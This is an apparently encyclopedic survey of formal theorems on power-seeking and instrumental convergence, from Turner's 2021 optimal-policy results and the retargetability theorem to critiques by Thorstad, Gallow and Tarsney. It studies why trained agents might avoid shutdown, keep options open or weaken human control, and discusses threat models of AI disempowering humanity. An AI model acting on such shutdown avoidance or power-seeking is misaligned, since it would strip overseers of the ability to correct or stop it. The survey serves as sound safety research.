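# Retargetability and power-seeking in trained agents: formal results since 2021

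## The 2021 theorem and what it left open

In AI safety research, power-seeking is an agent's tendency to keep its options open, gather resources and stay in operation because doing so helps it achieve its other goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share such intermediate aims. Steve Omohundro put forward a version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it as a general thesis in 2012. Both arguments were informal. Critics, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspected that the worry came from attributing human instincts to machines.

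Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in certain environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) applied the 2022 result to the goals an agent might have learned in training. All of this work relies on a counting argument that first appeared in the 2021 paper.

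### Environments, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen at one moment, and an action is a move in one direction.

A reward function assigns a number to each state. Engineers use reward functions to train agents, but the 2021 paper uses them to describe an agent's goal, with higher numbers for states that better satisfy that goal.

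A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. It is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward after discounting for delay. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 1/2, a reward one step away is worth half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away is worth a quarter as much. When the discount factor is close to 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. As the discount factor approaches 1, only the average reward per step matters, so a policy's value depends on where the agent ends up permanently and not on the rewards it collects on the way.

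Turner and colleagues held the environment fixed and varied the reward function. In Pac-Man, for example, the maze and ghosts stay the same, but any assignment of numbers to screens can replace the usual score, including one that rewards dying. They asked whether one action would be optimal for more of these reward functions than another. There are infinitely many reward functions, so "more" cannot be a simple count. Its definition must also not depend on guesses about which reward functions are likely, because anyone who thinks one that rewards dying is especially likely will expect Pac-Man to die.

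### The Pac-Man example

Turner and Tadepalli use a simplified Pac-Man game to show how the counting works. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game at a cherry or an apple, whichever he prefers. If his utilities, the values he puts on the three final outcomes, are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, he goes left.

A permutation is a reshuffling of which outcome receives which value. Three values can go to three outcomes in six ways:

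| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Optimal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

These six utility functions make up an orbit, which is the set of all functions produced by permuting one function's values. Four of them favour survival and two favour death.

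The ratio is two to one because there are two fruits. If a function puts 10 on death, swapping the values of death and the cherry gives a function that favours survival, and so does swapping death and the apple. Each death-favouring function has two survival-favouring partners, and no two death-favouring functions share a partner. The same argument does not work in reverse. Swapping death and the cherry moves the 10 to death if it was on the cherry, but if it was on the apple it stays there, and the agent still goes right.

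Any three different values give the same split as 10, 5 and 0. With the tied values 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has only three members. One assigns 10 to both fruits and favours survival, while the other two assign 10 to death and one fruit, so either move is optimal. The 2021 definition counts only strict preferences, so one member of this orbit counts for survival and none counts for death.

That definition gives "most" a technical meaning. One action is optimal over another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. This is weaker than the everyday meaning because a tie is enough, but much stronger because it must hold in every orbit, including the orbit of a reward function built to make death attractive.

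### The theorem

The theorem extends the swap between death and a fruit to larger environments. If the options reachable after one action contain a relabelled copy of those reachable after another, then in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour the first action as favour the second.

An option here is a possible future, described by how much time the agent spends in each state. The options available after the first action contain a relabelled copy of those available after the second when a permutation that swaps states in pairs and leaves the rest unchanged maps every option after the second action to an option after the first.

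The proof starts with any reward function under which *b*, the action with fewer options, is strictly better than *a*, the action with more. Applying the permutation swaps the rewards of the exchanged states. Because *a* leads to the copy, the agent can now collect by choosing *a* whatever it could collect before by choosing *b*. Choosing *b* now yields at most what *a* yielded before, which was less, so the permuted function favours *a*. A permutation never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each function that favours *b* is matched with its own function that favours *a*. If *a* also opens up an option outside the copy that would be the single best choice under some reward function, then the opposite "most" statement, with *a* and *b* exchanged, is false.

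Turner and colleagues proved the result in two settings. One version holds at every discount factor but requires futures to match exactly at each step. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner illustrated this version with a trip to the grocery store. Before leaving, you can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to say that you hate them. After the insult, you can still do everything you could have done otherwise, except get help from the friend. The futures that follow the insult can therefore be relabelled to match some, but not all, of the futures that follow the request.

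Such exact matches are rare. The other version applies more widely because it deals with agents that maximise average reward, and so compares only where they can end up, either in a final state or in a loop of states they can repeat forever. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possible endings within reach.

The paper derives its shutdown result from this. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward will not stay forever in any one given state if it could have settled elsewhere. It may still pass through an ordinary state, as a robot may cross a particular spot in a room without staying there. But the agent cannot leave shutdown, so to avoid ending up shut down, it must never enter that state.

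The conclusion depends on how the modeller defines the states. In the 2021 paper, the "game over" screen shows the final position of the board, so different deaths are different outcomes. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on an identical screen showing only the words "game over". Turner agreed that agents maximising average reward would then have no particular tendency to stay alive, because every game would have the same final outcome. He suggested considering agents with a discount factor slightly below 1, who still care about what happens before the end, but one would have to check again whether the required symmetry exists in that case.

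### Power, and why shutdown has little of it

So far the argument has been about which actions are optimal. To connect it with power, Turner and colleagues borrowed from philosophy the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there, taken over many reward functions:

power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

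Here γ is the discount factor, *R* is a reward function drawn from some probability distribution, and *V*(*s*, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can collect under *R* starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. The factor in front turns the remaining sum into an average per step.

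A simple distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there whatever it does, so it gets one draw, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to remain in gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. If it can choose directly among *n* such states, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1). No state gives an agent an average below 1/2 under this distribution, so shutdown has the lowest possible average.

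Under other distributions the ranking can change. If the only reward is for being shut down, then shutdown is the most powerful state by this formula. The paper therefore states its results about power in the same way as its results about optimal actions. Across the permutations of a distribution, the state with more options has the greater power at least as often as the state with fewer.

One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. Seeking more power does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. In a small environment from the paper, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while another leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. On AXRP, Turner illustrated this with an agent that can teleport to every place on Earth except one. The agent could spend a turn on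 an upgrade that lets it reach the last place too, which would increase its power, but for nearly every destination the upgrade wastes time. The link between power and optimality holds when one action leads to a larger set of final outcomes and the other leads to a separate, smaller set.

### What the theorem left open

The theorem covers only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see the full state. Turner and colleagues pointed out that most real tasks hide part of the state and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expected the main conclusions to carry over but had no proof. The theorem also requires an exact symmetry between two sets of futures, which irregular randomness in an environment can break. Turner suspected that changing one transition probability by 0.0001 should not invalidate the whole conclusion, but this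 was also unproven.

The theorem also guaranteed less than the examples seemed to show. In the small Pac-Man game, four reward functions favor survival and two do not. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many favor survival as do not, and the guarantee would be the same with a thousand fruits. The 2021 paper raised the question of whether the incentive would be more pronounced if a million different permutations, rather than one, each satisfied the theorem's conditions. Turner and Tadepalli stated the conjecture quantitatively: if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Their retargetability theorem proves it.

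Counting gives every reward function in an orbit equal weight, so even a lopsided count is not yet a probability. The people who design AI systems try to write good reward functions rather than picking them from an orbit at random. Turner and colleagues conceded this point and answered only that it may be hard to specify the members of an orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking.

The theorem's largest omission is training. It assumes an agent that already pursues a given reward function perfectly, and does not address how, or whether, a learning process would produce one. In training, reward is a signal that adjusts a neural network, and Turner and Tadepalli note that this does not ensure that the network will maximise reward in new situations. Turner said on AXRP that the 2021 paper by itself should not significantly change people's views about real-world AI risk. He went further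 in May 2023, in a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post that accompanied the paper. He still considered the post's narrow technical claims correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) because its picture of what reward does in training was unrealistic.

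## The retargetability theorem and what its count means

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem compares two sets of outcomes, *A* and *B*, such as death and survival in Pac-Man. The decision procedure takes a parameter θ, which can be a utility function, a training reward or any other setting that determines its goal. *f*(*A* | θ) is usually the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in *A* given θ, although the proof works for any numerical score. A parameter favours *B* if *f*(*B* | θ) is greater than *f*(*A* | θ).

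### Simple and n-fold retargetability

A procedure is *simply retargetable* from *A* to *B* if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. As in the 2021 proof, the permutation pairs each *A*-favouring parameter with its own *B*-favouring one, so every orbit has at least as many parameters that favour *B* as favour *A*.

To get a larger majority, Turner and Tadepalli define *n*-fold retargetability. For each orbit, there must be *n* permutations that meet three conditions:

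1. Each permutation turns every parameter in the orbit that favours *A* into one that favours *B*.
2. The results all belong to the set of parameters under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same result, even if they start from different *A*-favouring parameters.

The requirement to stay within the set matters when some parameters are excluded. If engineers would use only reward functions that rank shutdown highest, any permutation that moves the top value elsewhere produces a reward function outside the set. A reward-maximising agent is then not retargetable away from shutdown.

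The ban on overlaps is easier to overlook, but without it, two partners for each *A*-favouring parameter do not guarantee a two-to-one majority for *B*. Turner and Tadepalli give an example whose parameters are the six orderings of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The procedure favours *A* for 132, 213 and 321, and *B* for 123, 231 and 312. Swapping the first two numbers, or the first and last, turns every *A*-favouring ordering into a *B*-favouring one. Each *A*-favouring ordering therefore has two *B*-favouring partners, as in Pac-Man, but the split is three to three because the orderings share partners. For example, 132 and 213 both lead to 312.

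### The proof

The theorem states that if a procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from *A* to *B*, then in every orbit

number of parameters favouring *B* ≥ *n* × number of parameters favouring *A*.

Suppose that *k* parameters in an orbit favour *A*. Applying the first permutation to them gives *k* different parameters, because a permutation never turns two different parameters into the same one. These all lie in the orbit, are allowed, and favour *B*. The second permutation gives another *k* parameters favouring *B*, none of which appeared in the first batch because overlaps are banned. After *n* permutations there are *nk* different parameters favouring *B*, which proves the inequality.

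The proof does not depend on how the procedure makes its decisions or on what *A* and *B* contain. The theorem applies to power-seeking only when someone chooses *B* to be a set of outcomes that an agent can reach by staying alive or keeping its options open.

### What the count leaves out

As in the 2021 definition, a parameter that makes *A* and *B* equally likely counts for neither side. An orbit of twelve parameters might contain nine ties, two parameters that favour *B* and one that favours *A*. Twice as many parameters then favour *B* as favour *A*, but only a sixth of the orbit favours *B*. The theorem does guarantee that *B* is at least as likely as *A* for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of every orbit, or two thirds when *n* is 2. Ties count towards that share, which is eleven twelfths in this example.

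The count also doesn't reflect how strongly the agent favors one option over the other. Suppose an orbit has three parameters. Under one of them the agent chooses *A* with probability 0.99, and under each of the others it chooses *B* with probability 0.51. *B* again wins the count by two to one, but with a parameter picked at random from the three, the agent would choose *A* about two thirds of the time. This cannot happen with a deterministic procedure.

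A procedure can be retargetable in the theorem's sense even if nobody can steer it. The definition restricts what happens to parameters that favour *A*, so a procedure with no such parameters meets it automatically, for every *n*. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a procedure that ignores its parameter and picks at random among five actions, four of which belong to *B*. They count it as "trivially" retargetable. A procedure that always picks the one action in *A* is not retargetable.

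More surprisingly, comparisons that hold for "most" parameters can form a cycle: A can be more likely than B for most parameters, B more likely than C, and C more likely than A. The following procedure chooses among three outcomes, with probabilities that depend on which of three parameters it receives. The three parameters form one orbit.

| Parameter | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|
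| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Two of the three parameters make X more likely than Y, two make Y more likely than Z, and two make Z more likely than X. The procedure is 2-fold retargetable for each of these pairs. The same pattern appears in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. So if most parameters favour X over Y and most favour Y over Z, it does not follow that most favour X over Z.

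One repair is to add up the probabilities across the orbit instead of counting wins. Every outcome in the table then has the same total, so the circle disappears. The repair needs a stronger form of retargetability: if *A* leads by some amount under a parameter, *B* must lead by at least that amount after the permutation. This condition also rules out the earlier example in which *B* won twice by a small margin and lost once by a large one. Turner welcomed the proposal and agreed with the parts of it he had checked. Procedures that choose with certainty don't need the repair, because counting wins and adding up probabilities give the same result for them.

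### From a majority to a probability

An orbit count gives a probability only if all the parameters in the orbit are equally likely. Suppose *n* parameters favour *B* for every one that favours *A*, but each parameter favouring *A* is *w* times as likely to arise as each one favouring *B*. The odds in favour of *B* are then *n* to *w*. With a 500-to-1 majority, the odds are even if *w* is 500, and 2 to 1 in favour of *A* if *w* is 1,000. The theorem gives a lower limit for *n* but doesn't determine *w*, which depends on how people design and train the system.

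In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises three objections to using such counts as evidence of existential risk. He aims them at the 2021 theorem but suggests that many of his remarks also apply to the later theorems.

### Premise shifting

The argument that AI agents will disempower humanity needs the strong premise that many intelligent agents would pursue power, or something like it, to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad objects that the theorem instead supports the claim that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. He compares power with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that shutdown avoidance helps to explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was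 already trying to disempower them, but not why an agent would try. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents who care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

This objection does carry over. Thorstad had already applied it explicitly to the retargetability theorem and to Krakovna and Kramár's extension in an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that people will build AI agents that seek power over the world. But the retargetability theorem could in principle address disempowerment directly, because *A* and *B* can be any sets of outcomes. *A* could contain the outcomes in which humans stay in control, and *B* those in which they do not. Someone would then have to show that a real training process is retargetable from *A* to *B*, and Turner and Tadepalli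 offer what they call speculation about that.

### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad's next objection starts from an environment in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room offers several futures and shutdown offers only one, so most reward functions favour the rooms. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of the futures in either room. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland.

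If that conclusion is right, telling AI agents about Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. The alternative is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer but points out that it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The newer theorem makes the problem worse. If Dreamland has a thousand final outcomes for every one in the rooms, and the agent picks its favourite outcome, then in every orbit at least a thousand times as many goals lead it to Dreamland as to the rooms. The same difficulty arises in reverse in Pac-Man, where Turner agreed that giving every game an identical final screen would remove the tendency to survive.

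One could reply by counting only the outcomes that the agent's objective distinguishes. Thorstad does not consider this reply, though Turner and Tadepalli do something similar when they study rewards that depend only on certain features of an outcome. If every allowed objective gives all the sheep-counting states the same value, swapping the value of just one of them with that of a room produces an objective outside the allowed set. The definition of *n*-fold retargetability forbids such permutations, so Dreamland counts as a single outcome and loses its majority.

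This reply requires some knowledge of the agent's objective before the counting starts. The same rule applies to the rooms. An agent that cares only whether a certain patient recovers distinguishes two outcomes, however many states the hospital has. To revive the argument for shutdown avoidance, one would have to show that real agents' objectives distinguish more outcomes among those they can reach while running than among those that follow shutdown. That seems plausible for many objectives, since a running agent can affect more of what the objective is about, but it does not follow from the theorem.

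### Do permutations matter to the agent?

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down, even though most permutations of those numbers would have led it to do something else. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that most goals give a capable agent a reason to weaken human control, but agrees that the theorem describes tendencies across possible goals, not facts about any particular agent.

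Thorstad thinks the most natural reading of the theorem is that an agent with shutdown-seeking values was lucky, because it could easily have ended up with one of the permutations. He objects that a permutation can be possible without being one the agent could easily have had. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he could not easily have had those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime without making him much more likely to have become a criminal. He expects that a superintelligent agent with imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data could not easily have had most permutations of its values either.

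Part of this objection loses its force against the newer theorem. The parameter no longer has to be the agent's values. It can be the reward function that engineers use in training, and they could have written a permuted one. The procedure is then the whole training process, which does respond to such changes. However, Thorstad's 2024 paper also objects to what he calls designer neutrality, arguing that a result that assumes nothing about the designers shows at most that they need to use some judgement. The example of the old lady does not show whether their judgement will be good enough, because Thorstad's own values come from a moral education that worked, while people who worry about AI doubt that training will work as well.

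### Random desires without orbits

Two other philosophers have studied the same question by drawing an agent's goals at random and calculating what it would probably do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every complete way the world could go. He assumes that each world has the same expected value to Sia, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much it likes another.

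In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, some can have an advantage. If all the values come from the same normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several independent values, so it tends to fall near the middle and is less likely to be the highest of the three. The advantage is limited, though, because each of three acts has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

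A bias towards keeping options open appears when choices come in sequence. Suppose each day Sia can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes whose values all come from the same distribution, the first has a one in ten chance of being the best, so Sia will usually wait. The odds between any two complete plans are still even, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

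Gallow finds no such general bias towards survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. If its desires are random, Sia is much more likely to play at the first step than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. The example does not contradict the theorems, because the safe option, like shutdown in the 2021 model, ends the agent's choices. But it does show that an agent may have to risk death to keep its options open. Gallow adds that getting rid of humans might even reduce the number of choices Sia faces, since other agents tend to force decisions.

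Gallow's third assumption also reintroduces the Dreamland problem. If the ten prizes were identical cans of soup, Sia would have little reason to wait for a better one. But under this assumption, Sia's desires for the cans are independent, as if they were ten unrelated prizes.

Clark replies to Gallow that people's power to override an agent lowers the agent's chance of achieving almost any goal it holds as settled, whatever the distribution of goals. But Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

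### Tarsney's ranking of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also uses random goals but assumes less about them. The agent maximises expected utility over a finite set of at least three outcomes. Every permutation of its utilities is equally likely, no range of utilities has zero probability, and the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney thus directly assumes the equal weighting needed to turn an orbit count into a probability.

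He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. "More power" can then mean four things, and he proves a different result for each. In every case the agent chooses between a stronger and a weaker position.

| What the stronger position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Everything the weaker one offers, and more | More likely than not |
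| Everything the weaker one offers, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | Probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of what the weaker one offers, and more | At least as likely as not |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | More likely than not |

The case closest to the 2021 theorem is the one where one position offers a relabelled copy of the other's options plus something extra. Even there, the extra option may not lead more agents to choose that position. Suppose the first position gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second offers a choice of two lotteries. One has probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the first position's lottery with X and Y swapped, and the other has 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Anyone who prefers X to Y takes the first position. Anyone who prefers Y to X takes the second, and would do so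 even without the additional lottery.

Tarsney finds a tendency towards survival. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and he assumes, with some idealisation, that a living agent could bring about the same one by doing nothing. Survival then offers everything that death does and usually more. Gallow would distinguish outcomes more finely. He allows the agent, Sia, to care about which choice it made, so dying and staying alive but idle count as different outcomes. A living agent then cannot reproduce exactly what death offers, and Tarsney's argument does not work as it stands.

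He also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the other nine perfect prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and the other nine worthless prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes doesn't change either preference, so all the utility functions in each orbit favor the same position, but the two orbits favor different positions. Neither position is therefore better for "most" utility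 functions in the sense of the 2021 and 2022 theorems.

For this reason, Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict little in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. He thinks it would predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals would make such power attractive unless the alternative was already very good or gaining power required great sacrifices.

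An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects rivalry when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but leaves open exactly when seeking power means taking it from others.

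## Which decision procedures are retargetable, from simple rules to reinforcement learning

The retargetability theorem matters only if decision procedures that someone might build meet its conditions. Turner and Tadepalli check this first for simple rules that choose among known options, and then for agents that must learn what their options are. They prove the results about simple rules in full but rely mostly on informal argument for the learning methods that engineers use.

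### Rules that depend only on expected utility

Proposition A.11 in their paper covers six main rules. Each takes a utility function and a finite set of options. If an option is a gamble, the rule uses its expected utility.

- A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility.
- A minimiser picks the option with the lowest.
- A Boltzmann chooser picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(*u*/*T*), where *u* is the option's expected utility and *T* is a setting called the temperature. At low temperatures it nearly always picks the best option, and at high ones it picks almost at random.
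- A best-of-*k* chooser draws *k* options at random and takes the best of them.
- A satisficer picks at random among all options that reach a fixed threshold.
- A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best tenth.

If *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, then under each of these rules, every orbit has at least *n* times as many utility functions that favour *B* as favour *A*.

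Theorem A.13 explains why such different rules behave alike. It applies to any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities and the number of options. The options' labels don't affect these probabilities, so if death and the cherry swap utilities, they also swap probabilities. The theorem even covers an agent that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to 1.

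To see how the proof works, suppose that a rule favours *A* under the utility function *u*, and that a permutation φ swaps *A* with a copy of it inside *B*. Writing φ*u* for the permuted function and *p* for the probability of choosing from a set,

*p*(*B* | φ*u*) ≥ *p*(*A* | *u*) > *p*(*B* | *u*) ≥ *p*(*A* | φ*u*).

The first inequality holds because the copy now has the probability that *A* had before, and *B* contains the copy. The middle inequality is the assumption that the rule favoured *A*. The last inequality holds because *A* now has the probability that its copy had before, which was at most the probability of *B*. So φ*u* favours *B*.

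When there are several copies, each permutation must leave the other copies in place. After *A* swaps with one copy, that copy is more likely than any other, so swaps with different copies cannot produce the same utility function, as the theorem requires.

Theorem A.13 drops the optimality assumption but keeps the 2021 paper's requirement of exact symmetry. *B* must contain exact copies of *A*, and the permutations must leave the full set of options unchanged. Only whole copies count, so if *A* has two outcomes and *B* has three, the theorem guarantees a ratio of one to one, though Turner and Tadepalli conjecture three to two.

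A Pac-Man who always picks death, by contrast, responds to the label "death" whatever its utility, so no permutation redirects him.

Quantilizers can have a similar bias. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each option a probability regardless of its utility, and then draws from the highest-utility fraction of that distribution. Proposition A.11 covers only a uniform base. Suppose instead that the base gives death a probability of 98% and each of the two fruits 1%, and that Pac-Man draws from the top half. He then dies with a probability of at least 96% under all six ways of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A base that made power-seeking plans rare could similarly protect against them. Turner sees a comparable bias in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy demonstrations and changing a utility function does not redirect it.

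### How strongly the rules favour survival

Turner and Tadepalli compare four rules on the six permutations of Pac-Man's utilities. The fruits are interchangeable, so his probability of survival depends only on the utility assigned to death. Each row below represents two permutations.

| Value of death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser, temperature 1 | Satisficer, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
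| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | almost 1 | 1 |

At temperature 1, the Boltzmann chooser behaves almost like the maximiser. At temperature 11, its choice would be so close to random that it would be more likely to survive than to die under all six permutations. Even with death worth 10, it would be more likely to choose one of the two fruits than to choose death.

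The satisficer favours survival only when death is worth 0. In the other four permutations, death and one fruit both reach the threshold, and the satisficer picks between them at random. According to the paper's caption, two thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival under each rule, but the figures for the satisficer show one third. The theorem still holds because no permutation makes the satisficer favour death.

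The satisficer's count depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 qualifies, so it acts like the maximiser. With a threshold of 0, all three outcomes qualify, and survival is more likely under every permutation.

These differences disappear if one averages the probability of survival instead of counting how often each rule strictly favours it. Across the six permutations, every rule in the table gives an average survival probability of 2/3, as does choosing an outcome at random. This is because a rule that doesn't depend on labels must give the three outcomes equal average probability, and Pac-Man survives in the two that are fruits. By this measure, the satisficer is as likely to survive as the maximiser, even though it strictly favours survival half as often.

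### The first move in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is notoriously hard for AI agents because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli use proofs and informal arguments about the game to reason about what agents would do after training, without running an experiment.

The player starts on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Let *A* contain only "down" and *B* the other four actions. An agent that takes the first action with the highest reward is 4-fold retargetable, because swapping the reward for "down" with that of any other action redirects the agent to that action.

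A learner must first discover the rewards. The paper considers a bandit algorithm, a simple learner that tries actions over 100 trials and records the reward from each. It usually repeats the best action it has found, but with probability ε it tries another at random. Because rewards never vary, one try reveals an action's value.

The chance that the learner never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)^100. If ε is 0.1, this is about 8%, so the learner usually ends up choosing like the maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that the learner is also 4-fold retargetable. The argument needs enough exploration, though, because the bound rises to 78% if ε is 0.01.

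Turner gives a more extreme example with a trillion actions, only two of which lead to a chocolate bar. A learner with limited time will almost certainly never find the chocolate, so moving the reward to it will not redirect the learner.

Retargetability over actions can have the opposite effect from retargetability over outcomes. Suppose an agent playing a game has five actions and will die unless its first action is "down". If the parameter assigns values to actions, most parameter settings lead the agent to pick one of the other four, and it dies. If the parameter assigns values to final outcomes, most settings lead it to go down, because it can reach most outcomes only by surviving.

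Turner and Tadepalli compare retargetability over actions to turning a steering wheel at random, and retargetability over outcomes to driving to a random destination. A Pac-Man who moves at random soon runs into a ghost, but one who picks a distant ending at random has to stay alive to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli think agents that are retargetable only over actions are less worrying, but also less useful.

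### Leaving the first room

To study longer-term behaviour, Turner and Tadepalli ask whether the agent leaves the first room. A reward function assigns a number to every possible screen, and the agent tries to reach the screen with the highest number it can at step 1,000. Some screens can appear then only if the agent has left the room. These greatly outnumber the others because there are many combinations of score, inventory and location. If there are *n* times as many of these screens as others, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many reward functions make an optimal agent leave as make it stay.

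Turner and Tadepalli give no figure for *n*, and its size depends on counting screens that differ only in score as separate outcomes. Thorstad's Dreamland objection applies here too, because an agent may not care about such differences. Turner and Tadepalli also acknowledge that a typical reward function over screens would look like random noise to a person. A learning algorithm would have trouble finding anything useful in it.

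In a simpler case, the reward depends only on which items the agent holds at the end, with separate values for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The agent can get a key without leaving the first room but must leave to get any of the others. Swapping the key's value with that of a sword, a torch or an amulet gives three ways to redirect the agent. If all values are positive, the guaranteed ratio for an optimal agent is three to one, however many screens the game can display.

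Searching through every possible sequence of 1,000 moves is impractical, so engineers use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error with reward as feedback. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. They argue that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values would then make the agent leave to get the sword.

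They acknowledge, however, that such an agent could also finish with both the key and the sword. Since both have positive value, an algorithm that reliably found the best inventory would leave the room even without the swap. Redirecting the agent therefore matters only if the algorithm sometimes finds a worse inventory.

DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action with a neural network, cannot be redirected in this way. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from published results in which basic DQN scored zero in the game, meaning it never picked up the first key. If only items earn reward, DQN receives zero reward at every step of training, whatever the items are worth. Swapping their values therefore doesn't change what it learns, and it stays in the first room.

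Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, remembers places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further. Turner and Tadepalli think it is probably retargetable because it can discover many possible inventories and return to them, but they do not prove this.

### Does better training lead to power-seeking?

From this contrast, Turner and Tadepalli infer more generally that changing the reward should change which outcome an agent brings about, because a useful training method can teach an agent many different tasks. As training methods improve, they should be able to redirect agents towards outcomes that require power. If the theorem's conditions hold, training on most reward functions in each orbit will then produce agents that seek power.

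For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for the game's opening state and 0 for everything else. It will learn to stay there. If the rewards for the opening and the ending were swapped, a sufficiently capable algorithm would train an agent that beats the game, but a weak one would never find the ending. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli similarly argued that training agents was not yet dangerous because the agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

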